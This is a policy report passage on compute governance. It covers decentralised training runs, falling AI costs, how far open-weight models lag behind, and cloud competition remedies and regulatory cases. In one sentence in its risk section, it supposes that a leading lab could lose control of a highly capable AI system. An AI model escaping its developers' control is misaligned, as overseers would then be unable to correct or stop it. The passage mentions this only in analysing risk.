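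Decentralised training projects have so far been less decentralised than the name suggests. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest decentralised run to date. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join or leave freely, and a blockchain-based system rewarded contributors whose work improved the model. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s by rated speed, so contributors needed far more than a gaming computer, and the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would have required their machines to be in declared facilities. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) counts about 20 contributors. They exchanged their results through storage from Cloudflare, an American internet company. A government that wanted to stop the run could have approached Cloudflare or Covenant AI, the organisation behind the project.

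A smaller project came closer to using home computers. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Each machine held only part of the model, which makes it harder to steal but also means that an authority can't seize the whole model from any one contributor. The project still relied on a few machines run by its organisers.

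### How far decentralised runs are from the frontier

The compute estimates for each run in the table use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, except for Grok 4, whose figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Run | Training compute, FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 |
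| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The hardware gap is even larger. Twenty contributors with eight B200s each have about 360 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million, about 4,000 times as many.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did slightly worse on several other tests. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run in early 2026 should have needed only about a twentieth of Llama 2's compute, but Covenant-72B used about 55%. The comparison is rough, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, because the models had different data and training recipes. But it suggests that a small project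 doesn't automatically get the efficiency gains that leading labs do.

The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but thought this unlikely to happen by 2030. The main obstacle is finding enough machines. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest of its kind. At its peak, it had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

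Bitcoin is a more worrying precedent for a regulator. Its miners have built up about $30 billion of machines and buildings, and the same money could buy enough AI hardware for a training run six times the size of Grok 4's. Miners invested that much because Bitcoin pays them. A decentralised AI project would probably have to offer similar returns to reach the frontier, and it would be competing with Amazon and Google for chips.

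Decentralised training runs are much closer to fixed regulatory thresholds than to the frontier. If their compute kept growing 20-fold a year, one would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B. The frontier would have moved further ahead by then, but European officials would have to decide who was responsible for the new model.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may be easier to spread out. A model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeeded. The machines that generate the attempts don't need to exchange results constantly and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect, which had trained INTELLECT-1, coordinated more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. INTELLECT-2 seems to have performed worse than the model it started from in tests that Kryś and colleagues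 cite, though the cause is unclear. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a conventional centralised setting.

### What still works

Export controls remain useful because dispersed training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the controls could also consider memory speed and the links between chips within one machine. Even a training run without an organiser depends on contributors who bought their chips from vendors, so controls on vendors matter more as operators become harder to find.

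According to modelling described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), training on dispersed hardware is feasible at extra cost, and chip registries and whistleblower programmes would help restore oversight.

### The falling cost of a given ability

A company can gain a model's abilities without training anything if it can run someone else's trained model. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

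Better chips explain only a small part of the thirteenfold yearly fall in price. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. That leaves a nearly ninefold yearly fall (13 divided by 1.49) with other causes, such as smaller models that are better trained, more efficient software and perhaps lower profit margins.

How fast prices fall depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold drop per year for one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold drop for another. It also finds that running benchmarks with the newest models costs about as much as before, or more, so customers who always want the best model have not seen the same savings.

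Cheaper models do not necessarily lead to more operators. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' newest models are also becoming the cheapest way to get a given level of performance. If so, most customers will keep using the labs' models on large operators' machines. The argument is convincing for ordinary customers, but a criminal whom OpenAI has refused would pay more for a model that no company can stop him from using.

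### How far open models trail

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, so the lag behind the labs' unreleased models must be longer.

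Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters fits on about 13 H100s, which would cost roughly $400,000 to buy and far less to rent for a week. A cloud company could refuse to host the model, but that wouldn't affect someone who owned the chips. Large operators keep more control over mass use, because running a million copies at once takes far more hardware than most groups could assemble without their help.

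### Why efficiency helps both leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explain how abilities can spread quickly while the same companies stay ahead. They describe two effects of greater efficiency: an access effect, which lets more developers afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets each developer train a better model than before. The developers with the most compute use the same efficiency gains to reach new abilities first.

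Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A leading lab spends $1 billion on a training run and raises its budget 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs have been growing. A smaller company keeps its budget at $100 million. After about two years, the smaller company can match the lab's original model, which gives it a potentially dangerous ability. By then, the lab is spending about $14 billion and its newest model uses 138 times as much effective compute as its first, so the smaller company has fallen further behind.

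With a constant budget, the lab would stay ten times ahead. That lead would matter less for tasks with a natural limit, such as reading handwriting, because no model can improve on one that already reads it perfectly.

The access effect also depends on how fast methods spread. Labs can delay it by keeping their methods secret, which may be one reason Covenant-72B was so inefficient. Developers can speed it up through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Kryś and colleagues list distillation among the main ways that abilities spread.

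### Risks at the frontier and risks at a fixed level

Some risks depend on having a model more capable than everyone else's. A lab might use one to speed up its research so much that no rival or government could keep up, or might lose control of a system that no one else's models could contain. These risks stay with the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. Measures aimed at those companies should keep working, because distributed training and efficiency gains both help the leaders stay ahead.

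Other risks depend on a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon stays dangerous after a better model appears. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the largest developers to discover such abilities first, so testing models from a handful of labs can give early warning. But the warning may be short, because at the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI estimate, an open model with the same ability could follow the closed one within three to seven months. After that, governments would have to rely on measures that don't depend on controlling compute, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

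Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. A model's ability to find flaws in software is most dangerous while those flaws are unfixed. If defenders use the leading labs' models to find and fix them before open models catch up, the same ability does less damage once anyone can download it. A few months' lead would help a company that updates its software every week much more than a hospital that updates it once a year.

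The short lag also limits what a government can gain by slowing only the leaders. Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, a delay nearly as long as the three-month lag. Open developers might slow down too if they depend on copying the leaders, but an American law would not require the Chinese company behind Kimi to wait.

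## Competition policy and public compute as forces against concentration

Governments find it cheaper to oversee five large operators than 500 small ones, but competition authorities in Europe and Britain are trying to reduce the market power of some of the large ones. Advocates of public compute, machines that a government pays for so that universities and small firms can use them, share that aim. However, several of the proposed remedies would not increase the number of operators and would only change how they may treat their customers and competitors.

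### The case against concentrated cloud markets

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, makes the American case for regulating cloud providers. Amazon took 31% of the world's cloud revenue, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, or two thirds together, while the top three American commercial banks have 35% of their market. Ramzanali's later essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Why the Cloud Needs Competition", gives newer shares of 29%, 20% and 13%. These figures include ordinary business computing, but the same three companies also owned about 55% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

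Ramzanali argues that customers can't discipline the three companies by threatening to leave. A customer that changes provider has to retrain staff and rewrite software. It may also have to pay egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out but not for moving it in. Private discounts make prices hard to compare, and free credits attract start-ups just when they are choosing a provider.

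The large cloud companies supply, invest in and compete with the same AI developers. Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one of the three large cloud companies gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner.

Egress fees are less of a barrier to switching cloud providers for frontier labs than for ordinary businesses. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would cost $50, and moving a 10-petabyte dataset would cost $500,000. Both are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Long contracts, such as Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Amazon, and a shortage of chips probably tie labs to their suppliers much more than egress fees do.

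Vipra and Myers West had made a similar case in 2023 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argued that concentration also made AI less safe, because cloud companies were rushing products to market to protect their position. But a market with more competitors might rush just as much, and five labs would find it easier than 50 to agree on a slower pace.

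### Power over who can use compute

Vipra and Myers West's greatest concern was political. They thought control of compute was "cementing the control of firms that already dominate the tech industry". A company that can refuse compute to a developer can decide which products reach the market, whether or not it raises prices. Compute governance could add to this power by legally requiring the same company to judge its customers.

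Governments gain power from concentration too. An official who can get a dangerous customer cut off with five phone calls could get a newspaper or an opposition party cut off the same way. One of Ramzanali's own proposals, designating cloud computing as critical infrastructure, would extend the American government's reach. Among other things, it would support using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to allocate cloud capacity for defence.

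Spreading compute among more operators would make such abuse harder, but for the same reason it would make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Legal safeguards avoid this trade-off. For example, the law could require a government to get a court order before suspending an account, and require operators to publish how often they refuse service.

### Separating clouds from AI models

Ramzanali's main remedy is structural separation, which bans one company from owning two lines of business that conflict. A 1906 American law applied this rule to railways that owned coal mines. Under Ramzanali's draft bill, a company that rents out computing infrastructure would have 12 months to separate that business from any business that develops or sells AI models or other software. The separated companies could not share staff or directors.

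Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would then have a new owner but run the same data centers. The number of operators would stay the same, but the cloud company would no longer have its own lab to protect. Vipra and Myers West add that separation would make clear which company was responsible for a model's safety.

The bill leaves a large gap by exempting machines that a company uses only for itself. Google could sell its cloud business and keep the chips that serve Google DeepMind and its advertising. If each business got half of Google's compute, two owners with 12.5% of the world total each would replace one with 25%. The top five owners' share would fall from 71% to 66%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall by about 310 points, to between 950 and 1,050. A regulator would have one more company to deal with, and DeepMind would still have no outside supplier to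 check its records.

Meta would be exempt as long as it rented nothing out. SpaceX, which develops models and rents data centers to Anthropic, would probably have to give up one of the two. It could comply by keeping its machines for itself, which would leave labs with fewer independent suppliers.

### Neutrality, interoperability and other remedies

Neutrality rules, which resemble the duties of a railway or telephone company, would require a cloud provider to treat similar customers alike and not favour its partners when chips were scarce. The rules would limit the power of large operators without adding new ones. They could increase the number of developers, since a small lab would have a better chance of getting chips.

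Neutrality could also conflict with enforcement that relies on cloud providers refusing service. Ramzanali's rule protects customers who want "lawful and reasonable use", so a provider could still cut off a lab that broke a legal ban. Refusing a customer on suspicion alone, or under a voluntary safety policy, would be legally riskier. Lawmakers who want cloud companies to act as gatekeepers would therefore need to write the grounds for refusal into law.

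Ramzanali would also require providers to let customers take their data out without charge, and to make their services work together through open standards. A biotechnology company could then keep its data with Amazon, train a model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips and run it on Google's cloud. Small operators would find it easier to win customers, so more of them might survive. But a developer refused by one provider could also move to another more quickly, and could more easily split its work among providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Regulators could offset some of this by also requiring providers to keep usage records in a common format.

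Two of Vipra and Myers West's proposals concern the chip supply. Separating cloud companies from chip design would leave Google's TPUs with a firm that had a strong incentive to sell them to neoclouds, which would probably increase the number of operators. Stricter merger control would keep existing companies from merging. Nvidia, for example, abandoned its planned purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC intervened.

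| Remedy | Number of operators | Main effect on compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Separating clouds from AI models | Same, or slightly higher if companies keep private machines | More independent records of what labs do |
| Neutrality rules | Same | Providers need clear legal grounds to refuse service |
| Portability and interoperability | May rise slowly | Customers can move or split work more easily |
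| Separating clouds from chip design | Probably rises | More chips pass through a sale that a government can license |
| Stricter merger control | Stops mergers from reducing it | Companies keep separate records |
| Public compute on new public machines | Rises slightly | A government may have to inspect its own machines |
| Public compute rented from large clouds | Same | Little change |

Only some of these remedies would make oversight harder. Separation and neutrality would limit what large operators can do to their customers without much changing the number of companies a regulator has to supervise. Interoperability and the sale of in-house chips pose more of a problem, but mainly for bans that one willing operator could defeat.

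### Whether oversight would hurt small providers

Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to do little harm to competition because the duties would cover only large-scale providers and workloads costing at least tens of millions of dollars. They make this argument in a footnote and leave a fuller analysis to others.

A rough calculation supports them for simple duties. Suppose that keeping records and verifying customers costs any provider $2 million a year, while protecting models against state-backed hackers costs $100 million. The table compares these fixed costs with each provider's revenue, assuming it rents out every chip all year at $2.50 an hour, except for CoreWeave, where the table uses actual 2025 revenue.

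| Provider | Yearly revenue | Records and customer checks | Strong security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, the threshold of the November 2026 licence rule | $17 million | 12% | About six times revenue |
| 3,800 H100s, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | $83 million | 2.4% | 120% |
| 38,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | $830 million | 0.24% | 12% |
| CoreWeave in 2025 | $5.1 billion | 0.04% | 2% |

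At these prices, a customer would pay about $20 million for the 10²⁵ FLOP run and $205 million for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, so both fit Heim and colleagues' description. Record keeping would hardly affect a company able to host the larger run. Strong security would be a greater burden, because 12% of revenue could be most of a new provider's profit. Some of that cost would probably be lower at a smaller site, but requiring all the security measures at once would still make it harder for a new company to grow as CoreWeave did. A government could phase in the requirement or help pay for it.

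Heim and colleagues' reply also depends on raising the threshold as chips get cheaper, since a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller providers. They acknowledge that oversight by the American government might make foreign public bodies less willing to buy from American providers.

Ramzanali's plan would be harder on small providers, although its purpose is to increase competition. It sets no minimum size for the providers it covers, on the grounds that small businesses play no meaningful part in the market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. Ramzanali would have Congress adopt the 2024 customer-identification proposal but remove the duty to report large AI training runs, which civil society groups had called unworkable. A neocloud with 758 H100s would have to pay to identify its foreign customers, but the government still wouldn't learn from it which of them were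 training large models.

### Competition cases in 2026

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission applied the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms, to cloud services for the first time. It designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026), the Commission had opened its investigations in November 2025 and told both companies its preliminary view in June 2026. The Commission's reasons were that the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades.

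The companies have six months to comply with rules that require them, among other things, to make it easier to move data and switch between software services (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. For a company with annual sales of $400 billion, that is $40 billion, more than three times the maximum fine under the EU AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission is still investigating how well the law suits cloud computing.

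The designation does not cover Google, the largest owner of AI compute. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft objected to this omission and that Amazon said it would appeal. The Commission chose companies for their importance to business customers, so its list of gatekeepers would be a poor guide to which operators matter most for frontier AI.

Britain has moved more slowly. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025, after a long investigation, that competition in cloud services "is not working well" (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*). It then considered giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on each company. Both had cut their switching fees by October 2026 (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The regulator wanted further changes but did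 not open a full cloud investigation, keeping that option under review (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). It did propose strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (Competition and Markets Authority, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

The US Congress considered several bills on digital platforms after a House investigation in 2020 but passed none. Ramzanali's early 2026 essay still described the cloud industry as unregulated. None of these cases would break up a cloud company, so they would probably leave the large operators in place but make them compete harder for customers.

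### Public and national compute

A public compute programme adds an operator only if it buys and runs its own machines. The plan for the American programme, the National AI Research Resource, called for at least 18 providers so that no single company could capture it. Vipra and Myers West expected the programme to need a contract with a large cloud company anyway, because chips were scarce. Ramzanali lists the programme's pilot among the ways cloud companies give out free credits. Researchers who use these credits also learn to work with one company's tools.

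The EU has built more of its own capacity through EuroHPC, a joint body that buys supercomputers with member states. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100. That is roughly 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At 34% utilisation, JUPITER would need about two years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, even if it did nothing else. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened the same year, has fewer than a quarter as many chips.

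The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be much larger. In 2025 the Commission proposed up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips and funded by public and private money. With chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, one site could complete Grok 4's training run in about 75 days. All five together would have only about 6% as much compute as had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They would barely reduce the hyperscalers' share, but a regulator enforcing a ban could have five more operators to watch. The sites would be easier to inspect than most neoclouds, though, because they would be large, well known and dependent on public money.

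A government that runs its own machines would have much the same conflict of interest as Google has with DeepMind, since officials would be checking a project that their own ministers supported. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks for an alternative to corporate and state control in the economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. In the systems that lasted, users could help change the rules, and monitors answered to the users. A government could apply this to a national supercomputer by giving universities and small firms seats on the board that allocates computing time. This would be harder at the frontier, where a single training run can occupy a whole machine for months and leave no time for other members.
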